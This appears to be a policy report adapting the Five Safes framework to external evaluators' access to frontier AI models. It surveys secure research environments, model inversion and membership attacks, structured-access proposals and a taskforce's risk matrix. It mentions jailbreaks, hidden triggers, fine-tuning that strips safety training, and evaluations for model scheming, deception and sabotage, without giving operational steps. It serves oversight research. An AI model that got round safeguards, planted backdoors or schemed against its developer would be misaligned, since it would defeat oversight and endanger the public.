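# Applying the Five Safes framework to access to AI models

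## The Five Safes and the problem of access to AI models

The Five Safes is a framework for deciding who may use confidential data and on what terms. It splits the decision into five questions, about projects, people, settings, data and outputs. Felix Ritchie devised it in the winter of 2002–03 at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) to describe a secure laboratory where outside researchers could analyse sensitive records. Statistical agencies, data archives and health bodies in many countries have since adopted it, and legislators in the UK and Australia have written versions of it into law. Companies that build advanced AI models now face a similar decision, because outsiders need to examine the models to test their safety, but the companies worry about what might leak.

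### Origin and wording

ONS collects returns from businesses and publishes totals. In the late 1990s, academic economists became interested in the individual records behind those totals. ONS could blur or delete identifying details in household survey records before sharing them, but Ritchie's *Secure access to confidential microdata* (2008) explains that this rarely works for business records because it tends to destroy what makes them worth studying. ONS therefore kept the business records on its central server. Researchers logged on from a terminal, ran their analyses on the server, and took away only the results that ONS staff had cleared. This Virtual Microdata Laboratory opened in January 2004 and grew from about 10 projects to over 90 within eighteen months, according to Ritchie's *Access to business microdata in the UK* (2005).

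According to Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, the ONS board had seen the plan at the start of 2003, along with a framework of four dimensions: safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs. The laboratory's planners left out "safe data" because they assumed the data were unsafe. ONS added it from 2007 to describe its open and partly anonymised files in the same terms. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton (2016) report in *Five Safes* that the framework's name arose from a Google search made in 2013 by somebody in New Zealand, whom they never identified.

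*The ‘Five Safes’* (Ritchie, 2017) gives the usual wording of the questions. The custodian, the body that holds the data and grants or refuses access, answers them.

| Dimension | Usual question | What the custodian looks at | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | Purpose, law, ethics, public benefit | Managerial |
| Safe people | Can the researchers be trusted to use it in an appropriate manner? | Skills, training, incentives to follow the rules | Managerial |
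| Safe settings | Does the access facility limit unauthorised use? | Storage, computer systems, supervision | Managerial |
| Safe data | Is there a disclosure risk in the data itself? | How much identifying detail the file contains | Statistical |
| Safe outputs | Are the statistical results non-disclosive? | Tables and findings on their way to publication | Statistical |

A result is "disclosive" if a reader could learn something confidential from it about a particular person or firm. For example, a table of average factory profits by town is disclosive if a town has only one factory, because the average is that factory's profit.

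### Five scales and one judgement

The framework's designers meant "safe" as a matter of degree. A file with ten-year age bands is safer than one with exact birth dates, and a supervised room is safer than a laptop on a train. But the word sounds like a verdict, and Green and Ritchie report that in the early 2010s organisations began to read it that way. They took any setting that was not "safe" to be "unsafe", so a solution had to pass on all five dimensions. Desai and colleagues borrow a comparison with the graphic equaliser on a stereo, where the listener moves each slider separately and judges the sound as a whole. The custodian likewise judges whether the five dimensions together secure safe use, whatever the mix.

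Agencies often release the same survey in several forms, and Green and Ritchie compare three of them.

| Control | Public download | Licensed research file | Secure laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Some: online application | High: a person reviews the application |
| People | None | Some: licence | High: compulsory training |
| Settings | None | Some: online guidance | High: isolated environment |
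| Outputs | None | None | High: staff review every output |
| Data | Very high: full anonymisation | High: little geographical detail, for example | Minimal: direct identifiers removed |

Anyone can download the public file, including someone with bad intentions, and the custodian has no say in what they do with it. All the protection has to come from the file itself, which therefore loses a good deal of detail. The licensed file goes to researchers who have applied for it and accepted conditions, and they work on their own machines. The custodian has some reason to trust them but cannot watch them, and even careful people lose discs and forget instructions. The custodian therefore removes much of the detail, though less than from the public file. In the secure laboratory, nearly all the detail stays, and protection depends mainly on the application, the training, the sealed computer system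 and the check on results before they leave.

Health research has developed the laboratory model considerably. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English medical records, covers the primary care records of over 58 million people, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The Bennett Institute explains in *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* that researchers never browse the records. They write code and test it on dummy data, the platform runs it on the record-holders' own servers, and the researchers see only aggregated results. Two people independently check those results before release. The data would be very unsafe as a public download, but the arrangement as a whole can be sound.

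An entry of "none" in the table means that there is no control. Ritchie wants the custodian of a public file to record that its use is uncontrolled, and objects to saying that the question of use does not apply. The protection is the same either way, but recording that use is uncontrolled makes clear to everyone which limitation the custodian has accepted.

The custodian is meant to discuss the five questions separately before combining the answers. Suppose a statistics office asks whether researchers may use a dataset for epidemiology, and someone replies that it depends on the computer facilities. Desai and colleagues reject that reply because the hardware does not affect whether the research is ethical and lawful. The office should assume that an adequate facility can exist and answer the question about purpose. If it later finds that no such facility exists, the project is still a proper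 one, but the arrangement fails on settings.

This separation helps people organise a discussion. It would be a mistake to read it as a claim about how the risks behave, and Green and Ritchie show why with a small formula. Someone who thinks in terms of trade-offs supposes that

safe use = f(people, setting)

so that better people make up for a weaker setting at some predictable rate. Green and Ritchie propose instead

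safe use = f(people | setting, setting | people)

where the upright bar means "given". How likely a researcher is to blunder depends on the computer system, and how well the system's controls work depends on whether the researcher has learned to use them. Nobody knows the values, and no common unit exists in which to express them. Adding up five scores would therefore produce a number with no meaning. Green and Ritchie count the lack of measurement as a strength, because it pushes decision-makers to collect evidence and argue for a judgement. It also leaves the framework without a minimum. Two custodians can work through the same five questions in good faith and disagree about how much control is enough.

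### Why the managerial controls come first

Projects, people and settings are managerial controls, which govern the circumstances in which someone uses the data. Data and outputs are statistical controls, which the custodian applies to the numbers themselves. Ritchie advises settling the managerial controls first and using the statistical ones to deal with any remaining risk. This is because custodians grant access for research, and every detail they remove from the data rules some research out. Application forms and training courses cost money and require patience, but they leave the data intact. Desai and colleagues would also avoid "fiddling with the data", other things being equal.

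Green and Ritchie treat the order as a suggestion because other things are often not equal. Anonymising a file for public release takes a large effort once and then costs almost nothing, however many people download it, while a laboratory has to pay for training and checking as long as it stays open. Sometimes the custodian also has no choice about the level of detail in the data and must adjust everything else to suit.

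ONS found early on that managerial controls also have a limit. Its laboratory made it practically impossible to remove data electronically, but a researcher could still memorise a company's figures and leave with them. Ritchie's 2005 paper describes this as an irreducible risk. Since no further technology would help, ONS turned to the people dimension, with compulsory training and contracts that made a researcher's institution responsible for discipline. Earlier contracts had a nominal value of £1 and gave ONS no credible threat against a researcher who broke one, because it could only reclaim the pound or leave the researcher to face criminal prosecution.

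### Who wants access to AI models, and why developers hesitate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually a large language model. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Some developers, the companies that train and hold models, publish the weights. Others keep them private, and people outside the company use these closed models through an app or a programming interface.

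External evaluators are people or organisations outside the developer who test or study its model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the defence think tank RUSI, describes several kinds of evaluation. Evaluators examine whether a model could help with a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack, and whether it shows covert behaviour such as deception or sabotage. They also try to break through its safeguards and measure how much practical help it gives a malicious person with a real task. METR, for instance, assesses how far models can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Governments also evaluate models. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests leading systems before their public release and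 assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

How much an evaluator can find out depends on the depth of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what each depth allows.

With black-box access, the evaluator queries the model and sees its responses. This is enough to discover many dangerous capabilities, but evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so their findings depend heavily on their skill at prompting.

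Grey-box access lets an evaluator see or adjust some of a model's internals. For example, the evaluator may see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and can use these probabilities to estimate directly how likely a dangerous answer is. A black-box tester would have to ask the same question many times and count the dangerous answers. Grey-box access may also allow fine-tuning, which means training the model briefly on examples the evaluator chooses. This can reveal abilities that ordinary prompting misses.

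White-box access covers all of a model's internals. The evaluator can read and change activations, the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer, and can use gradients, which show how a small change to one value would affect the result. Researchers have used such methods to find harmful behaviour that question-and-answer testing missed.

Charnock and colleagues and Hurel and colleagues define these labels differently, although the second group drew on the first group's scheme. Access to a model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it generates before answering, is black-box access for Charnock and colleagues but grey-box access for Hurel and colleagues. For white-box access, Hurel and colleagues include the weights, while Charnock and colleagues allow for structured access, in which the evaluator performs chosen operations through a controlled interface and the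 weights stay on the developer's servers.

The depth of access also does not track danger very closely. Evaluators often ask for a reduced-safeguard version of a model, one without its usual refusals or filters, to measure what it can do rather than what it will agree to do. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access, because the evaluator only sends queries. Yet their example of deliberate misuse is a malicious evaluator who asks such a version for help with a cyberattack.

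Developers have several reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who sees word probabilities can work out parts of the model's architecture, which is a trade secret. Tests of the safeguards produce a record of how to defeat them, and that record could leak. An evaluator with several clients may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, usually just before a product launch. As a result, according to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations.

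Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably contain these risks with safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and supervised reading rooms. They argue by analogy and report no trial of the full set on a frontier model. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support and drew on 39 experts, are more concerned that no widely accepted framework matches kinds of evaluation to kinds of access and their risks.

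### What a translation has to settle

The Five Safes might supply some of that common ground, but someone must first decide what takes the place of the data. A statistics office protects records about people and firms, while an AI developer protects the model's weights, its training data, the settings of its filters and the transcripts of its own dangerous tests. A leak of the weights also does more than disclose information, because anyone who copies them has a working tool. Ritchie's advice to leave the data until last is harder to apply to models too. A statistician can blur a postcode and still have a usable file, but the nearest equivalents for a model are leaving its safeguards on or hiding its internals, and either may conceal what the evaluator came to measure.

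The developer holds the model and so seems to be its custodian, but it is also the party under examination. ONS once faced a milder version of this conflict. In Ritchie's 2005 table, one aim of "safe projects" was that research should not embarrass ONS. The agency nonetheless accepted that researchers might find serious errors in its published figures, and judged the quality control worth the embarrassment. A developer with a product to launch has more to lose from bad findings, and much of an evaluator's job is to look for them. Whether the developer should answer all five questions alone is therefore an open question, as it seldom was for a statistics office.

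The potential harm also differs from the one ONS faced, which was disclosure and mainly affected the person or firm in the record. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of giving evaluators access, from theft of the model to logins that still work after the evaluation ends, and add weaponisation as a possible outcome. Weaponisation could harm people with no connection to the developer or the evaluator. Refusing access also does harm, because an evaluator who sees too little may miss a dangerous capability and give a false assurance. Desai and colleagues make a similar point about government, where data owners rarely consider what society loses when they reject a valid project. A developer that considers only the security risks is likely to restrict access in the same way.

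## Where the framework has already been applied to AI

Secure research environments, such as the ONS laboratory, already apply the Five Safes to AI by name. They face a difficulty when researchers train a model on confidential records and then want to take the model out of the facility. No published scheme appears to apply the framework by name to outsiders who want to examine a frontier model or study the logs of what people type into one. Several proposals for that kind of access have similar parts under other names, and the idea behind most of them dates from 2022.

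### A trained model as an output

Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that some statistics need more checking than others before they leave a secure environment. A table of counts is "unsafe" because a cell with a count of one may point to a single person, so someone has to inspect each table. Regression coefficients are "safe" because they summarise all the records together and in practice reveal none of them. A machine-learning model also reduces many records to a set of numbers, so at first sight it seems "safe" too.

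Ritchie and colleagues give three reasons why it does not. A large regression might have a hundred coefficients, while a model can have millions of parameters in a file that nobody can read through. Some models, such as support vector machines, store some of their training records by design. The large number of parameters also lets a model fit unusual individuals very closely, which makes them easier to find.

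An outsider can exploit this in two main ways. In a membership attack, the outsider has somebody's details and wants to know whether that person was in the training data. Models usually give more confident answers about records they were trained on, so high confidence suggests that the person's record was included. If all the records came from an HIV clinic, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. In a model inversion attack, the outsider uses the model's parameters to reconstruct the training records. The reconstruction may be only approximate, but people are good at recognising a face from an imperfect copy, and a doctor might recognise an unusual tumour.

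A British project called GRAIMATTER spent eight months on these problems. Jefferson, Liley and colleagues published its recommendations in September 2022 as the *GRAIMATTER Green Paper*, and Reel, Cole and Jefferson summarise them in *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models*. HIC, a secure environment at the University of Dundee that operates under the Five Safes, follows a similar path in HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*. ("TRE" stands for trusted research environment, the usual British name for these facilities.)

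### From application to release

The changes begin with the project application. The GRAIMATTER team wants applicants to give new information about the model they plan to train, so that ethics and data governance boards can assess the risks. HIC asks at the start whether researchers intend to bring a trained model in, and whether they intend to take one out. If their plans change during the project, HIC may have to reassess its governance, which can add to the cost.

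A pre-trained model may contain someone else's confidential data. HIC scans the files for viruses, as it would with any software, and also wants evidence that the researchers are allowed to bring in any data the model contains. That evidence can be an existing agreement, a demonstration that the model holds no individual records, or a formal statement. HIC may also need a contract with an outside organisation to set terms for data sharing and protect intellectual property.

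GRAIMATTER recommends training models with software that limits the settings researchers can choose. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes such a toolkit, SACRO-ML, which GRAIMATTER partly funded. One of its checks covers decision trees, which use a series of questions to sort people into smaller and smaller groups. Standard software allows a group of one by default, and that group describes a single person. SACRO-ML warns researchers about risky settings, using limits that the environment's staff keep in a file researchers cannot edit. HIC asks researchers to document the training data, how they prepared it and the settings they used, because staff will need this information for the final check. GRAIMATTER also recommends new training courses for researchers, staff and board members.

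When the researcher asks to take the model out, staff attack it. They cannot know what methods somebody will invent after release, so SACRO-ML includes tests that favour the attacker. In one, the attacking program knows which records were in the training data and learns how the model's answers about them differ from its answers about other records. In another, the program takes a record with one value missing, such as a blood type, and tries every possibility to see which makes the model most confident. Staff then compare its success on two sets of people:

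attribute risk ratio = share of training records guessed correctly ÷ share of other records guessed correctly

Any useful model helps people make guesses about people outside its training data, because it has learned real patterns. Smith and colleagues therefore count a leak only when the program guesses correctly more often for training records than for other records, so that the ratio of the two rates is above 1. If the program guessed correctly for 12% of the training records and 4% of the others, the ratio would be 3, and the model would be leaking information about the people in its training data.

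HIC reserves the right to refuse release after such tests, but it does not state a score at which a model fails, partly because nobody has agreed on one. Ritchie and colleagues report that environments have no guidelines yet on where to set the threshold. They describe the traditional guidance on disclosure as "we know it when we see it", but staff cannot see the risk by looking at a file of parameters.

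Later work deals with this mainly by sorting models into classes. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, by Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, sets out 28 recommended actions across six phases, from design to release. Each action has a responsible role and a priority of "must", "should" or "could". The paper also places projects in tiers according to how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. GRAIMATTER had already warned that some models might never be safe to release. For models that store records, a 2025 poster, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments*, gives the option of keeping the model behind a controlled system and letting trusted users query it.

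### Why this does not settle the frontier case

In all this work, the records are the asset, and staff test the model because it might leak some of them and so harm the people in the data. A frontier developer has to protect the model itself, and tests for leaked records do not measure how dangerous the model is. A model trained entirely on published chemistry papers would contain no confidential records and could pass every test described above, but it might still help somebody make a weapon.

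The purpose of an attack also changes. Staff in a secure environment hope the attack will fail, and they can block the release if it succeeds. An evaluator attacks a frontier model to learn what it can do, so a successful attack is a finding that someone outside the developer usually needs to hear about.

The decision about release also differs. The operators of a secure environment decide at the end of a project whether the model may leave, and after that they have little control over what people do with it. The developer of a closed model has already decided not to release the weights, but must still decide what a visitor may do with the model. The part of the secure environments' work that carries over most directly is the option of answering queries from trusted users. Ritchie and colleagues would not claim more than this for their own analysis, which concentrates on structured data such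 as medical records and excludes large language models as less suited to development in secure environments.

### Access to frontier models and their logs

*The Controls That Let You Work* applies the Five Safes to AI, but it addresses data security when researchers use AI tools rather than access to the models themselves. The closest example in substance is a pilot that Anthropic began in February 2026 and describes in *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). Research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR wanted to study how people use the company's model, Claude. Each group submitted a proposal with a list of questions to ask about every conversation, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version.

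The researchers never saw users' conversations. The groups first tried out their questions on a public collection of chats, much as OpenSAFELY's users test their code on dummy records. Claude then read about 250,000 real conversations for each group on Anthropic's servers, answered the questions and grouped similar answers into clusters. The system dropped any cluster that covered too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic's staff then read every cluster description, and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of them. The company also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results, and they identified nobody.

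These controls cover all five of the framework's questions, which need little adaptation because conversation logs are confidential data about people. However, one control has no counterpart in a statistics office. Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described misuse, but removed descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Removing them protects those safeguards, and would have been necessary even if every user had been anonymous.

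Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, and kept the final decision about which results to share. It limited its right of review to privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and material that would help people break its rules, and the groups were free to publish unwelcome findings. The pilot shows that a company can run such controls with three groups it trusts, but is weaker evidence of how the company would treat groups it doesn't know.

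*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) had earlier described several ways to share logs. Users could donate their own, companies could publish summary statistics, or researchers could access the company's records, either directly or by having the company run queries for them. Anthropic's pilot uses the last approach. Nicholas thought that direct access carried the greatest privacy risk, and doubted that technical protections could reduce it enough.

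### Structured access

Controlled access to models is usually called structured access, a name Toby Shevlane gave it in 2022. Developers then tended either to publish a model for anyone to download or to keep it entirely to themselves. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* recommends structured access as a middle course. His main example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Researchers had black-box access to it, while OpenAI set rules on use, watched for violations and could end a user's access. A developer that discovers a serious harm can still withdraw a model shared this way, which is impossible once copies have spread.

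Shevlane wanted researchers to have deeper access than this. They could submit code for the developer to run on the model and receive only the results. He compares this arrangement to privacy-preserving analysis of health datasets, which is close to the setting where the Five Safes is used, though he does not name the framework in his summary. He also suggested that a neutral third party could decide which uses to permit.

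Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers to learn how much access researchers need. They sorted access into five kinds: querying a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, changing them, and having background information such as its training data. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get access to a suitable model, while others could observe a behaviour but not explain it without knowing how the developer had trained the model. Querying was enough for many evaluations at the time, but the interviewees expected that to change.

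Bucknall and Trager recommended a special research interface. It would show the scores for each possible next word, allow fine-tuning, keep old versions available so that others could repeat an experiment, and offer related models for comparison. They would give researchers only the access their work requires, much as a statistics office fits the detail in a file to the research question. But they reserve the interface for "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects", and their main recommendations do not say how to judge trust or relevance. Among more recent schemes, Charnock and colleagues count time as a dimension of access, and Hurel and colleagues relate kinds of access to risks.

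Developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) found that these frameworks contained little about who should get what access. OpenAI's, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties without defining who counted as trusted. They propose a grid that pairs user groups, from governments to the general public, with styles of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights. The developer would test the model under each style, consider each group's skills and resources, and mark each combination as supported by evidence, uncertain or probably too risky. It would also commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access.

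The grid makes decisions easier to compare and challenge, but it has no separate category for a project's purpose. Two trusted auditors fall in the same row even if one wants to measure political bias and the other wants to test whether a model helps with bioweapons. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, add a third element, the part of the model that people can access, and say that evidence about the risks and benefits of each style of access is scarce. Neither paper names the Five Safes in its main text.

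In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) come closer to how secure environments work in practice. They recommend vetting or accrediting researchers who need deep access, and giving them a special interface, a query system or a terminal on the developer's premises. They also warn that a research interface might serve a slightly different model from the public one, so anyone testing a product's safety should test the public version.

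The table shows how the main proposals address each of the five questions. From the third row down, the sorting is this report's interpretation rather than the authors' own. "None" means that a proposal's main recommendations include no control for that question.

| Proposal | Projects | People | Settings | Data or model | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIMATTER, in Reel and colleagues | Details of AI training in applications | Courses for researchers, staff and boards | Training software with limited options | None beyond existing practice | Simulated attacks; some models stay inside |
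| HIC | AI plans at the start | User agreement and penalties | Checks on imported models | Record of training data | Simulated attacks; right to refuse |
| Anthropic (usage logs) | Proposal and legal review | Known partners under agreement | Company's servers | Business customers' data left out | Minimum cluster size; staff read every cluster |
| Shevlane | Rules on permitted uses | Special logins for researchers | Monitored interface | Parameters stay hidden | None |
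| Bucknall and Trager | "Relevant", with no test given | "Trusted", with no test given | Secure research interface | Minimum sufficient access | None |
| Kembery and Reed | Only the typical uses of each group | Risk profile of each group | Part of the access style | Tests under each access style | None |
| Harrington and Vermeulen | Review of proposals | Vetting or accreditation | Interface, query system or on-site terminal | Depth depends on the research | Publication rules left to consultation |

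Secure environments put most of their new effort into outputs, but the proposals for access to models barely cover them. A likely reason is that structured access relies on the interface as the barrier. The developer decides beforehand what the interface can return, so checking each reply may seem unnecessary. Relying on the interface is reasonable if the only worry is that somebody will copy the weights, but it does not prevent misuse of a reduced-safeguard version, because the interface can work as designed and still return dangerous instructions.

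## Safe data: what has to be protected when the asset is a model

A developer has to decide what it is protecting before it can judge whether an interface or any other control is adequate. A statistics office rarely has to think about this, because the harm it wants to prevent is disclosure. Desai and colleagues define safe data by how easily someone could identify a person in the file. They mention that the term might also cover how sensitive the contents are, but set this aside because, they argue, no breach occurs unless someone identifies an individual or a group.

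Statisticians can roughly estimate the risk that someone in a file will be identified. One measure is k-anonymity, which a file has if every combination of identifying details in it matches at least k records. If k is 10, an intruder who knows a neighbour's age, sex and district will find at least ten matching records and have at most a one-in-ten chance of picking the right one. Desai and colleagues point out that such figures depend on guesses about what the intruder knows, but the figures still let a custodian compare two versions of a file.

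Desai and colleagues set sensitivity aside, but it becomes the main concern when the asset is a model, because someone can ask a model for help with a cyberattack without identifying anybody. Green and Ritchie's later wording of the question is easier to adapt. They ask whether the level of detail is appropriate, that is, whether the data contain enough for the project to go ahead and whether they contain anything the project does not need. A developer can ask both questions about an evaluator's access to a model.

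### Seven risks and an outcome

The RUSI taskforce behind Hurel and colleagues' report tried to list what could go wrong when evaluators get access to a closed model. It held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. The 39 experts included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier developers. Google, itself a frontier developer, supported the project, so the list may lean towards developers' concerns.

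The table lists the taskforce's seven risks and shows weaponisation as a possible result of them. The last column, which sorts the risks by victim, is an inference from Hurel and colleagues' definitions, as they do not sort the risks this way themselves.

| Risk | What happens | Who mainly suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | The developer; also the public if the copy is dangerous |
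| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model | The developer; also the public if the new model is dangerous |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for instance by planting a hidden trigger | The model's users |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards with crafted prompts or hidden instructions | The public |
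| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals confidential material | Depends on the material |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's login | Depends on what the login opens |
| Access persistence | A login still works after the evaluation, and someone misuses it | Depends on what the login opens |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Someone uses the model to do real harm | The public |

Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of these threats are hypothetical, and most of their examples come from settings other than evaluation. To illustrate model theft, they cite OpenAI's suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Their example of access persistence is a contractor's folder left open to the public, which did not involve an expired login.

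In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In Five Safes terms, Meta had chosen something like a licensed research file, which gave it little control over what recipients did with the model.

The taskforce then rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that the access is a main mechanism of the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps appreciably, and "low" means that it contributes only slightly or indirectly. A dash marks a combination the taskforce did not rate.

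| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
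| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk, and that changing a model's internals carries the most. Their table supports this, with four "high" ratings for changing internals. They also write that queries and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk. The table supports this less clearly, because queries and evaluation data have one "high" each, while configuration, which covers things like the standing instructions a developer gives its model, has none. The ratings are expert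 judgements on a three-step scale, so there is no correct way to add up a row. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and expect people to revise them.

More seriously, the matrix sorts access by what the evaluator can interact with and has no row for the state of the model's safeguards. Querying a model falls in the top row, where weaponisation is a medium risk, whether the model refuses dangerous requests or answers them. By the taskforce's own definition, the risk seems to be high for a version with reduced safeguards, because an attacker without access to that version would first have to defeat the safeguards. The matrix also covers only risks that begin with people, so it leaves out the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions during a test.

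### Whose secret, and whose harm

A control can protect the developer without protecting the public. Withholding word probabilities, for example, protects trade secrets about a model's design, which matter a lot to competitors but little to anyone else. A developer that calls this "security" may be acting for commercial reasons while appearing to protect the public. An assessment would be clearer if it recorded what the developer could lose separately from how other people could be harmed.

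*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) offers another way to identify whose interests are at stake. It compares the framework with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy associated with Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the legitimate norms of its setting. A patient's test results may properly pass to a specialist but not to an employer, although the information is the same. A description of a flow must include the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes.

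Access to statistics usually involves two flows of information. A statistical office sends data to researchers, and then the office or the researchers send results to the public. Bailie and Gong match "safe people" to the recipients of the data. "Safe data" covers the subject and type of information in the first flow, while "safe outputs" covers the type of information in the second. "Safe projects" and "safe settings" cover the conditions under which information flows. The match is imperfect, and Bailie and Gong find its failures informative.

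Bailie and Gong write about statistics offices, but their questions can also be put to a developer. The developer is the sender and the evaluator is the recipient. The subject is harder to identify. Bailie and Gong mention a large language model as an extreme case, because it draws on text by and about so many people that nobody could list them. This hardly matters for a safety evaluation, since the evaluator isn't trying to learn about those people. The evaluator learns mostly about the model, and so about the company that made it. The developer is therefore in effect the subject as well as the sender, and unlike a statistics office, it is mostly protecting its own secrets.

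This description leaves out the people whom a weaponised model would harm. They are not the sender, the recipient or the subject, whereas in statistics the subject is normally the person whom a leak would hurt. None of the five questions covers bystanders, so a developer that adopts them will have to add one that does.

Bailie and Gong also observe that the Five Safes is a self-assessment. The framework does not specify who sends the data because the office doing the assessment assumes it is the sender. As a result, the framework does not account for the developer's conflict of interest.

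Their scheme leaves out one flow of data in an evaluation. The evaluator sends test questions to the developer's servers, and a developer that could read them could train its next model to pass. The test questions are therefore an asset too, and the evaluator needs them protected from the developer. Developers seem to accept this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, compared how developers treated outside testers of models current in autumn 2025. Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai all told it that they neither logged nor kept the testers' inputs and outputs.

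### Levels of access as levels of detail

The nearest counterpart to reducing the detail in a dataset is limiting what the evaluator can see and do. Charnock and colleagues have set out the possible degrees of restriction most fully. They distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time, which people tend to treat as one thing. They combine these into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

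| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries; versions from earlier in training; reduced-safeguard versions; raw chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; word probabilities; control over how the model picks words; the filters' responses | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator sets; direct access to the filters |
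| Information | Standing instructions; topics included in and excluded from training; statements about internal tests; how the filters work | Settings used when the model runs; detailed account of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; thresholds at which filters act |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

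Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update or a model that poses little risk, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for an even larger one, particularly if the decision to release the model depends on the results. They think developers could offer AL2 now. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

The information can be very limited at the lower end. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI telling METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator learns something from such a statement but has no way to check it. Full transcripts would allow a check, but they might also contain details about pathogens or ways round the safeguards.

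The three parts affect one another. An evaluator with very little time cannot make much use of long documentation. Word probabilities reduce the need for repeated trials, so they can partly make up for a lack of time. But some hidden flaws are very hard to find through queries alone, even for an evaluator who has seen all the training data. Time is the part that least resembles detail in a dataset, because another week of access does not change how dangerous the model is. However, if the developer keeps working on the model during the extra time, the evaluator may end up testing something different from what the public receives.

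Statistics uses similar levels. Desai and colleagues describe a British scheme that sorts datasets into five classes, from files with names and addresses to files in which even a patient intruder would struggle to identify anyone. The managers of a secure facility can decide which classes to accept before they see any particular dataset. A developer could likewise use AL1 to AL3 to set a policy before the first evaluator asks for access.

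The British classes, however, rank files by how easily someone could do harm with them, while Charnock and colleagues rank access by its depth. AL1, their lowest level, already includes the reduced-safeguard version and a description of how the filters and refusals work, although elsewhere in their paper they class that description as "substantial" information rather than "minimal". A developer that grants only AL1 out of caution has still handed over much of what could hurt the public. The higher levels mostly give the evaluator better evidence and expose more of the developer's trade secrets.

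Fine-tuning, which begins at AL2, is a partial exception. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks, whereas Hurel and colleagues put fine-tuning in their most dangerous row. They disagree partly because Hurel and colleagues worry about lasting changes that reach every later user, which cannot happen if the evaluator works on a separate copy. Hurel and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models. Using a separate copy does not prevent this, so an evaluator who can fine-tune freely may be able to make a reduced-safeguard version without asking for one.

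### When the safeguards hide the answer

A labour economist can usually work without the names in a survey, but a model's safeguards suppress the dangerous capabilities that some tests are meant to measure.

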